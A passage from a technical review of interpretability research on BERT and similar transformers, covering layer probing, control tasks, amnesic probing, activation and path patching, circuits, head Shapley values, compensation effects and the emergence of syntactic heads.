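However, the two measures give different depths. Most of the improvement in scores comes in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics and needs the deeper layers only for harder examples. The weights for grammatical tasks are concentrated in a few layers, while those for tasks involving meaning are spread over most of the model.

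Probing each layer separately also places coreference in the later layers. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), a probe for coreference links scored 73.8 on BERT-large's layer 0, only 74.6 on layer 13, and 80.9 on layer 20. A probe for labelling semantic dependencies, which link words by meaning, scored 93.8 on layer 16 but only 86.0 on layer 24. The cumulative method doesn't show declines like this, because a probe with access to all the layers can still use layer 16.

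The order is an average over many sentences, and BERT doesn't always follow it. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" means a sports team. By layer 2 or 3, the probes consistently predicted that "toronto" was the thing acted on, but its predicted entity type changed from place to organization only in layers 3 to 7. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a date. Its predicted part of speech changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its predicted entity type changed to organization in layers 4 and 5. So BERT can revise an early interpretation of a word as it incorporates more context.

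### Distance between words

Coreference links are usually longer than the other relations in these tests, so their greater depth might reflect distance more than meaning. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, using BERT-base and seven of the eight tasks. They confirmed the original measurements, then grouped the examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that the label depends on.

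For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as the data included longer examples. A difference in example length can therefore reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 when short and 5 when long, and named entities have 4 when short and 6 when long. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths, but a dataset with long dependencies and short named entities would put dependencies at 5 and named entities at 4. Slobodkin and colleagues found in BERT that dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range, but a higher one when all the dependencies spanned at least nine tokens and all the named entities spanned three to five.

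Giving both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths widened one gap by 1.24 layers, to more than 50 times its original size, and shrank another by 86%. Choosing the lengths separately for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

The results undermine the claim that a task's linguistic type determines its depth. A long grammatical link may need more layers than a short link that depends on meaning. But the order isn't arbitrary, because the data still rule out about 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. The remaining 196 include rankings from mixtures of lengths that would never occur in ordinary text.

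*Derivational Probing* (2025) avoids comparing tasks with different labels by looking inside a single grammatical tree. Its probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps the vectors into a space where distances match the number of links between two words in the tree:

$$d(h_i, h_j) = \|B h_i - B h_j\|_2$$

An algorithm then reconstructs the tree by connecting all the words so that the total distance is as short as possible. The study applied this method to cumulative mixtures of BERT's layers. It computed the expected layer separately for the structure inside small phrases, such as "positive reviews", and for the links from the main verb to its direct dependents, such as the link between "received" and "film" in "The film received positive reviews from critics".

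In both BERT-base and BERT-large, small phrases became readable first and links to the main verb last, for all four sentence types in the study. Distance may partly explain this order, because words within a phrase are usually closer together than a verb and its object. The layer at which the links to the verb formed also differed between sentences where BERT preferred the correct verb form and sentences where it didn't. But BERT-base got 984 of 1,000 sentences right, so its comparison relies on only 16 failures.

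### What the probe learns by itself

A probe trained on thousands of labelled words can memorize that "acting" is usually a noun. If it can do this from any vector that identifies the word, a high score shows only that the vector identifies the word, not that BERT has computed the word's part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. In their control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so the probe has to memorize them. They then compare the two scores:

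$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A hypothetical probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels has a selectivity of 35 points. A larger probe that scores 96% and 90% has a selectivity of only 6 points, so its extra point of accuracy is poor evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and found that the small neural networks then popular as probes had low selectivity. Which layer looked best also depended on the measure. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were much more selective.

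The cumulative score partly answers this objection. A probe that memorizes words can do so at layer 0, so memorization adds little to the improvements from later layers. But deeper vectors also contain information about neighbouring words, from which a strong probe could learn to work out the property itself. Researchers can limit this by using a weaker probe. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), for example, trains a separate logistic regression for each layer of four BERT-family models to find which layers distinguish an Italian construction.

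### Readable information that goes unused

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information by deleting it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, first train a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's vectors. If the classifier reads it along the direction $w$, a vector of length 1, they remove that direction from every vector $x$:

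$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\, w$$

For $x = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $x$ along $w$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Other directions may still encode the property, so they train a new classifier on the remainder and repeat until no linear classifier can predict the property. They then measure how much worse BERT predicts masked words. Deleting any directions makes predictions somewhat worse, so they compare the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

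Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's predictions suffered when that property was removed. So even if a probe reads a property accurately from a layer, that layer's encoding of the property may have little effect on BERT's decisions.

This test removes a property only to the extent that a linear classifier can read it, and it also removes anything closely correlated with that property. If removing part-of-speech information hurts BERT's performance, the cause could be lost information about which words are frequent.

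BERT does use some of the information that probes can read. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites 2022 research showing that BERT relies on a linear encoding of singular and plural to make verbs agree with their subjects. The encoding uses separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs, so a probe trained only on nouns could miss what BERT uses for verbs.

### The dispute over the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the probing evidence and concluded that it did not clearly support separate layers for surface features, grammar and meaning. Using their own probe, they also accounted for a token's position in the sentence and differences between training runs, and found regularities stronger than those linked to depth. They therefore doubted that depth was the best explanation of how BERT works. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and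 Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, had already found that the information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over several layers in a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT. They suggested combining layers instead of choosing the best one.

Penn later helped find evidence for layered organization. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compare the directions and lengths of a layer's vectors instead of using probes. They calculate one token's cosine similarity to every token in the text, then fit a straight line that predicts the tokens' vector lengths from these similarities. If the line fits well, they call the token a magnet. It is "attracting" if vectors closer to its direction are longer, and "repelling" if they are shorter.

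Across 100 paragraphs and five models, including BERT and Llama 3.2, repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a word's magnet score and whether it was a function word or a content word reached about 0.8, then declined with depth. This correlation does not show that one vector pulls or pushes another. Function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the pattern could reflect frequency more than grammar.

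Liu and colleagues also set magnet vectors in fine-tuned BERT models to zero. Removing the strong repelling magnets in early layers cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but spared tasks that depend on meaning. Removing the strong attracting magnets in late layers had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that removing the vectors changes the model's performance. But the tasks differ in more than grammar and meaning. A tagger needs a usable vector at every word, while a sentiment classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, which can collect the same evidence from several words.

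Studies of other models have not found one universal order. *MoLEx* (2025) reports that layer 11 of RoBERTa did well on almost all its linguistic probes, although the broad progression from surface features to grammar to meaning resembled BERT's. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that information about word meanings peaks around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32, whereas later layers are typically more informative in encoders. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which the training objective determined whether the most useful vectors were in the middle of a model or spread more evenly. BERT's order may therefore depend partly on its training to predict masked words, and not only on the structure of English.

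### Dropping whole layers

If later layers refine what earlier layers compute, a model should tolerate losing its last layers better than its first. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing whole layers from pre-trained models and then fine-tuning the rest. If layer 7 is removed, for example, the output of layer 6 goes straight into layer 8.

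BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet kept up to 98% of their original performance on the GLUE tasks after up to 40% of their layers were removed. The lower layers mattered most. Performance fell less on tasks that compare two sentences for similarity or paraphrase than on other tasks.

These results agree with the cumulative probes, which made most of their gains in the early layers. But removing an early layer changes the input to every layer above it, while removing the last layer changes only the input to the classifier. An early layer could be critical because later layers depend on the format of its output, even if it adds little information. Fine-tuning after the removal also lets the remaining layers compensate, so, as with pruned heads, the test shows only how many layers are enough.

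### Decoding intermediate vectors into words

Researchers can also apply BERT's output layer for masked words to a vector from an earlier layer. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary without training a new classifier. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, use this method to trace importance at a middle or late layer back to the input words.

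The method first multiplies each number in the layer's vectors by its gradient for the predicted class, as in the gradient scores for heads. This gives a score for every position, but by layer 9 the vector at "superb" also contains information from other words. The method therefore applies the output layer to the vector and gives each input word a share of the score equal to its probability. If the position has a score of 2.0 and its vector decodes as "superb" with probability 0.5 and "acting" with probability 0.2, "superb" gets 1.0 and "acting" gets 0.4. The method discards the remaining 0.6, which belongs to words that are not in the input.

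Hou and Castanon tested the method on RoBERTa-base, using SST-2 and a set of news articles in four categories. Removing the highest-scoring words reduced the model's performance more than removing those chosen by competing methods. The method also marked far fewer words as important for several classes at once. The scores use only the part of the model above the chosen layer, so they leave out what the earlier layers did.

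The method assumes that the output layer can decode vectors from every layer, although it was trained only on those from the last. Hou and Castanon call this assumption a conjecture. Mickus and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt it, because BERT's output layer could hardly use the feed-forward term without the constant offset. An intermediate vector without the right offset might decode into nonsense even if it contains the relevant information.

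The output layer also comes from the pre-trained model, while the vectors come from the fine-tuned one. Hou and Castanon expect the difference to be small, but *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) finds that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers, where their method is meant to be most useful.

### Words and context in GPT-2

Activation patching can test the claim that early layers handle words and later layers handle context. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, applied it to the 12-layer GPT-2. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in sentiment and replaced one layer's activations for one sentence with those from the other. It measured the effect with a linear probe that classified sentiment from the final layer with 95% accuracy.

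When the sentences differed in one sentiment word, such as "wonderful" or "terrible", patching at that word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3. The effect varied much less between contexts in those layers (0.038) than in later layers (0.356). Hatua concluded that early layers detect the sentiment of individual words.

A second test used 8,000 pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other changes. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua had expected context to matter most in layers 4 to 8. About half of the types of change had their largest effect in layer 11, and the rest in layers 0 to 2. Negation and sarcasm both had their largest effect in layer 11, so he found no sign that each has its own layer.

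The contrast between words and context is weaker than it looks, because several types in the second test only replace one sentiment word with another, such as "incredible" with "abysmal", and these also peaked in layer 11. The same kind of change therefore peaked at opposite ends of the model in the two tests, which suggests that the patching method affects the result.

The location of the information at the time of the patch may explain this. If "wonderful" affects the output through vectors at later positions, replacing its vector in layer 0 changes everything that later layers copy from it. Replacing it in layer 10 has less effect because most of the copying is over. The early peak would then show when information leaves the word, not which layer identifies its sentiment. Patching late layers can also have a large effect if the patch includes the positions that the probe reads, because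 no later layer can then undo the change. Researchers have to trace the information between positions to separate these possibilities.

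## How heads and layers act together

Scoring heads one at a time works only if their effects are additive. When heads duplicate or depend on each other, this method can attribute all of their joint effect to a given head, or none of it.

### Two heads under two rules

Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two heads, where 1 means that a head works normally and 0 means that it is off. Suppose that either head is enough to produce the output:

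$$F = a + b - ab$$

The output is 1 when either or both heads are on. The gradient for the first head is $1 - b$, which is 0 when the second head is on. Both the gradient and single ablation therefore give each head a score of 0, although turning off both heads lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Now suppose that the model needs both heads:

$$F = ab$$

This is the multiplication example from earlier, in which ablation and gradients both give each head a score of 1. Each method's scores add up to 2, although removing both heads lowers the output by only 1.

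Integrated gradients gave each head 1/2 in that example. They also give each head 1/2 if either head alone is enough, because each head's gradient is then $1 - t$ when both heads are at strength $t$, and this averages to 1/2 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value, a head's average effect over all orders of adding heads, is also 1/2 in both cases. If either head alone is enough, a head adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and the reverse is true if the model needs both.

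These two methods divide the output sensibly, but they give the same scores for opposite rules. What distinguishes the rules is the interaction term:

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

The interaction between two heads equals the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, minus the effect of removing both. A negative value means the heads can replace each other, a positive value means they need each other, and zero means their effects are additive.

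| Measure | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at full strength, each head | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one head | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, each head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction term | -1 | +1 |

BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair is feasible on a small dataset. But pairs may not be enough, because if any one of three heads suffices, removing two of them changes nothing. Testing every group of three would take 487,344 tests.

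### Shapley values for real heads

Shapley values take groups of every size into account, so they take a lot of computation to calculate. An exact calculation for 144 heads would require measuring the model's accuracy with each of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, estimated the values for XLM-R Base, a multilingual relative of BERT that also has 144 heads. They fine-tuned it on English only and looked for heads that hurt its performance in other languages. If $V(S)$ is the accuracy with only the heads in $S$ switched on, minus the accuracy with no heads, the Shapley value of head $h$ is

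$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[V(S \cup \{h\}) - V(S)\big]$$

where $S$ contains the heads that come before $h$ in a random order. Held and Yang sampled random orders and measured accuracy on 512 examples. They stopped testing a head once they were fairly confident that its value was positive, since they only wanted to find harmful heads. They also cut each run short when fewer than half of the heads were left.

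The runs were deliberately cut short to focus the estimate on mostly intact models, but this also changes what the score means. Removing one of two redundant heads has no effect while the other remains, and the run often ends before the second is removed. If no other heads interact with them, each head in a pair where either suffices gets only about a third of the score of a head in a pair where both are needed, whereas their true Shapley values would be equal.

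Held and Yang then removed the heads whose values were confidently negative, without retraining. On XNLI, a counterpart of MNLI in 15 languages, they removed four to nine heads per language, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points. Accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points when they chose the same number of heads by Michel and colleagues' gradient score, which doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Head 6-5 was one of the two most harmful heads in 14 of the languages, but it helped in Swahili.

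The largest gain was in part-of-speech tagging for Chinese, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after Held and Yang removed 18 heads. Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, so part of the gain depended little on which heads they chose. In 7 of the 13 languages with tagging data, they found no heads to remove. The estimates took about 100 times as much computation as gradient scores, and several days on one graphics processor.

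Some Shapley values for heads measure how useful each head is to a separate classifier, rather than how much it helped produce the model's answer. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates them for a classifier that uses measurements of a model's heads to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

### Attribution trees

A Shapley value also doesn't show where a head's information goes. Hao and colleagues tried to show this for BERT by linking words across layers in an attribution tree. They began with their integrated-gradients scores for attention weights and added them up over the twelve heads in each layer. The total $a^l_{i,j}$ is the credit for what position $i$ takes from position $j$ in layer $l$. A good tree has a high total score but few edges:

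$$\text{Tree} = \arg\max_{E^1, \ldots, E^{12}} \; \sum_{l=1}^{12} \sum_{(i,j) \in E^l} a^l_{i,j} \; - \; \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{12} |E^l|$$

Here $E^l$ is the set of edges kept in layer $l$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each edge. An edge qualifies only if its score is more than 40% of the highest score in its layer. In the last layer, any edge with a positive score qualifies, because Hao and colleagues found that almost all links there between [CLS] and other tokens had positive scores.

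They didn't search for the best tree, which would take too long, but built one greedily from the top down:

1. Choose the word that takes in the most credit from other words, added up over all layers.
2. Go down from layer 11 to layer 1. Whenever a qualifying edge connects a word in the tree to a word outside it, add the edge and the new word.
3. Place [CLS] at the top and connect it to every word in the tree.

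In one MNLI pair that BERT correctly classified as entailment, the lower part of the tree mostly connected words within the same sentence. Information collected at "supplement" in one sentence and "extra" in the other. Information from "add something extra" then flowed to "supplement", and from there to [CLS]. This suggests that BERT matched two phrases with similar meanings.

Across many examples, the typical distance between connected words depended on the task. For SST-2, it grew steadily with depth. For MNLI, connections were mostly local in the first two layers and again in layers 6 to 8, and were longest in the top three layers. Hao and colleagues conclude that BERT tends to process each sentence locally before comparing the two sentences.

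The trees are easy to read but can mislead. A high score means the prediction depends on a link, but the same information may not travel along the next link. "Extra" could pass one piece of information to "supplement" in layer 5, while "supplement" passes something unrelated to [CLS] in layer 12. Each word also joins the tree only once below [CLS], so the tree can't show a word that sends information to two others.

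### Influence along whole paths

To score a path as a whole, one can multiply the gradients along it. By the chain rule, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is the sum of these products over all the paths between them. Suppose that each of two layers passes a number on unchanged through the residual connection, and that a head adds 0.3 times the number. The total gradient is $1.3^2 = 1.69$, which divides into four paths:

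$$1.69 = 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.09$$

The largest term is the path that uses the residual connection in both layers. The smallest is the path through both heads.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, applied this idea to BERT. A pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of points that a path must pass through, and its influence is the sum over all paths that do so:

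$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_z \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}$$

The average runs over inputs $z$ on a straight line between mask tokens and the actual words, as in integrated gradients. Even a short sentence has at least $10^{11}$ paths through individual heads and residual connections, so Lu and colleagues searched greedily. For each input word, they chose the position in layer 1 that kept the most influence, then the position in layer 2, and so on. They then chose either one head or the residual connection for each step of that path.

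The experiments used BERT-base for short SST-2 reviews and a smaller BERT, with six layers of eight heads, for grammar tests. In one test, the model fills the gap in "the farmer that the assistants love [MASK] old" with "is" or "are". The influence of "farmer" stayed at its own position through most of the model, then moved to the gap through a head in the last layer. Across all tasks, residual connections made up 75.4% of the steps in the patterns.

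The heads still matter, because information from another word has to pass through at least one head to reach the gap. A path with five residual steps out of six would already be 83% residual. The figure suggests that information usually moves between positions only once or twice on its strongest path. Lu and colleagues think this helps explain why researchers can prune so many heads.

They tested the patterns by keeping only the points on them and setting everything else to zero. For this test they used only words that favoured the correct answer. Guessing would score 50%.

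| What remains | Accuracy on grammar | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 73% to 100% | 92% |
| Chosen positions in each layer | 96% to 100% | 97% |
| Also only the chosen head or residual connection at each step | 56% to 89% | 86% |
| The same, with all the heads in place of each chosen residual connection | 50% to 58% | 48% |

The chosen positions are clearly enough for the tasks, and heads can't replace the residual connections. But accuracy sometimes rises above that of the whole model, in one grammar test from 73% to 99%, which is suspicious. Keeping only words that favour the correct answer removes evidence for the wrong one, so this selection makes the task somewhat easier.

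The patterns also capture only part of the positive influence, 14% to 21% for grammar and about 1% for SST-2. BERT-base evidently spreads sentiment over a huge number of paths, or at least no single path per word comes close to accounting for the result. Attention weights partly predicted which heads the patterns used. The chosen head had the largest weight in 46% to 59% of cases for grammar and 34% for SST-2, compared with 12.5% and 8.3% expected by chance.

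Two short reviews, "not good" and "not bad", illustrate how paths might explain a decision. In "not good", the paths from the two words didn't meet inside the model, and "not" counted much more strongly than "good" towards the correct answer, "negative". In "not bad", the path from "bad" passed through the position of "not" and counted strongly towards the correct answer, "positive", while "not" itself counted against that answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and as a negation only before a negative adjective, but two examples are too few to establish this.

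### Path patching and circuits

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, whereas path patching tests a connection by replacing what passes along it. Path patching replaces a head's output only for chosen receivers, such as the queries of one later head, while ordinary activation patching replaces it for everything downstream.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. They used the names task, in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". To test the connection from head A to head B, they:

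1. run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names;
2. run the original sentence again, but give head B what it would receive if head A had processed the unrelated names, with all other heads on the way to B unchanged;
3. recompute everything after head B and measure the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first found three heads with a large direct effect, which they called "name movers". These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four that reduce attention to "John". These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" occurs twice.

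The result is a circuit of 26 heads, a set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56.

It also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, mentioning "Mary" twice should make it choose wrongly more often. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" increased the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a similar sentence that repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

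But a circuit that performs the task may still leave out part of what the model uses. If either of two identical circuits suffices, as in the two-head example, finding one is enough to reproduce the output. Wang and colleagues therefore required a complete circuit $C$ to match the full model $M$ even after they removed any set of heads $K$ from both:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \approx 0$$

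Random sets produced only small gaps, but the worst set found by a search produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The 26 heads are therefore only part of the explanation.

### Compensation after a removal

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to the names in different ways.

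A backup head changes its output when another head is missing, so measuring its direct effect in the intact model can't reveal its role. This goes further than redundancy under the "either suffices" rule, where the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is present.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout switches off random values during training, which favours models with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used prompts that require a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared the direct effect of each layer's attention block on the leading answer's logit with the effect of swapping the block's output for outputs from other prompts.

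For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output did less damage than losing its direct effect alone, even though the replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the attention output in layer 18 made the direct effect of attention in layer 20 much larger. Some late feed-forward blocks also lowered the logit of the leading answer less than they had before. This compensation is called the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads, but it was only partial on average.

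Later layers may correct earlier ones even when nothing is missing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual connection. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution often made the next layer add some of it back, especially early in the model.

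So part of what looks like emergency repair may be ordinary correction. If one layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next normally cancels 0.3 of it, removing the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7. But Patrawala and colleagues warn that the repair they observed after a complete removal could have a separate cause.

They found no systematic reversal in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout may be why. This is in some tension with the idea that dropout causes compensation, since GPT-2 has the backup name movers. Backup heads and reversal between neighbouring layers are probably different things.

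All this evidence comes from GPT-style models. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, and their results suggest that it has redundant heads too, but they don't show whether the remaining heads changed their outputs to compensate. Testing for compensation in BERT would require measuring each head's direct effect before and after removing another, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole attention blocks.

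### What patching one head at a time misses

Researchers who study circuits measure the effect of each head separately and then describe the heads as parts of one mechanism. This assumes that a head's effect stays about the same when an earlier head changes, and compensation gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that patching one head at a time can't always test this assumption. Suppose that head B's output is always twice head A's, with normal values $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and consider two possible rules for the model's output:

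$$F_1 = b, \qquad F_2 = b + (a - 1)(b - 2a)$$

If we patch A to 0, B also changes to 0, and both rules give 0. If we patch B to 0, A stays at 1, and both rules again give 0. No other single patch can tell the two rules apart either, because one of the two brackets is always zero. But if we set A to 0 and hold B at 2, $F_1$ is 2 and $F_2$ is 0.

The problem grows with the number of heads. For cubic formulas and straight-line connections like this one, patching heads separately leaves 30.0% of the formula undetermined with two heads and 71.4% with five. Connections in real models aren't exactly straight lines, so single patches reveal a little more. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches always gave some information about an interaction in the class of formulas tested. Patching both places together still made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible,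 in mean squared size, in 171 of the runs.

Kadu and colleagues therefore propose measuring the effect of B twice, once with A normal and once with A changed. If $a'$ and $b'$ are the replacement outputs, the difference is

$$T = \big[F(a', b') - F(a', b)\big] - \big[F(a, b') - F(a, b)\big]$$

This is the interaction term from the two-head example, with normal and replacement outputs in place of on and off. A test on GPT-2's names circuit used a head that reduces attention to "John" as A and a name mover as B. Changing A altered B's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, and the change was also small in a repeat with 24 new prompts.

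This supports the names circuit, but the test holds the name mover's output fixed, so it leaves out the main way A affects the name mover. The researchers also call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The same test would suit BERT well because it needs only four runs per pair of heads on each input.

### Different circuits for the same task

A search may not find the same circuit twice, even with careful patching. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from an earlier sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". Their automated method repeatedly removed the connection with the smallest effect, and they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data.

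The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare words in a different way, because a circuit found with rare tokens generally also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Circuits also differed between repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency.

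The "either suffices" rule explains how this can happen. If two connections can replace each other, the search removes whichever has the slightly smaller measured effect, and then has to keep the other. A small change in the inputs can reverse the choice without any change in how the model works.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In these models, the circuits for the two tasks differed in both structure and function. A structural difference alone is not enough evidence of a separate mechanism, so each circuit also needs testing on the other kind of input.

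A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, even those the search discarded. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit reported as a list of heads may therefore depend on many connections that its diagram leaves out.

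Another approach is to retrain the model to use fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, penalized every active attention link while keeping the model's loss near its original level. The retrained GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible links, with a loss of about 3.50 instead of 3.48, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. Circuits that explained 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer needed as few as a quarter of the heads and a hundredth of the connections. Like pruning followed by retraining, this shows only what can be enough for a task.

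### Circuits in models that fill in masked words

Most circuit research uses models that predict the next word. Masked diffusion models are a closer match for BERT, since they too fill in masked words using context on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two of them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the next-word models they were trained from. All four have about 7 billion parameters.

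The names task and the task of choosing a year later than a given one depend mainly on the text to the left. The other two tasks, Countdown and infilling, require the model to consider the whole sequence. In Countdown, it combines given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase. For each model and task, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 connections with the largest integrated-gradients scores. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in either, and calculated the average layer of the credited components.

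| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the new models largely keep the old pathways, or change them only modestly, on tasks that depend on the text to the left. This sounds too strong given the overlaps, since an overlap of 0.088 means that the two sets share only about 160 of the 1,000 connections in each. Overlap is also a doubtful measure of change, because Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits varied a lot without any difference in function.

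The shift in depth is more convincing. On the two tasks that need the whole sequence, the average depth moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs of models, and this held when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts or kept fewer connections. A model that has access to both sides of a gap may be able to start combining the evidence in earlier layers. A circuit found in GPT-2 may therefore not occupy the same layers in BERT, even though both models have 12.

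The cause of the shift is less clear because the conversion changed both the training data and the way the models predict words. Kong and colleagues also compared only examples that both models in a pair answered correctly, which for Countdown was about 20% of the problems.

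## How pre-training and fine-tuning give parts their roles

Kong and colleagues found that further training can shift a task's circuit to different layers. BERT's heads and layers also get their roles from training. Before pre-training, the twelve heads in a layer have small random weights drawn from the same distribution. The layer adds the heads' outputs together, so swapping all the weights of heads 8-10 and 8-3 would not change what BERT computes. Chance therefore determines the direct-object head's number, but a new training run might still produce such a head somewhere, perhaps even in layer 8.

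### When syntactic heads appear

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, pre-trained BERT-base from three random seeds and tested it at intervals for heads that link words grammatically. A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. They adapted Clark and colleagues' method, letting each head guess the word that has the strongest link to word $i$ in either direction:

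$$\text{guess}_h(i) = \arg\max_j\, \max\left(\alpha^h_{i,j},\, \alpha^h_{j,i}\right)$$

For each grammatical relation, they chose the head with the most correct predictions. Their score is the share of words whose governor the chosen head identifies. This score isn't comparable with the 34.5% that Clark and colleagues reported for a single head, because the annotations determine which head to use for each word.

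To measure grammatical ability separately, they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is grammatical and "These patients do respect himself" is not. The test masks each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that BERT gives the original tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{all other tokens})$$

BERT is right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

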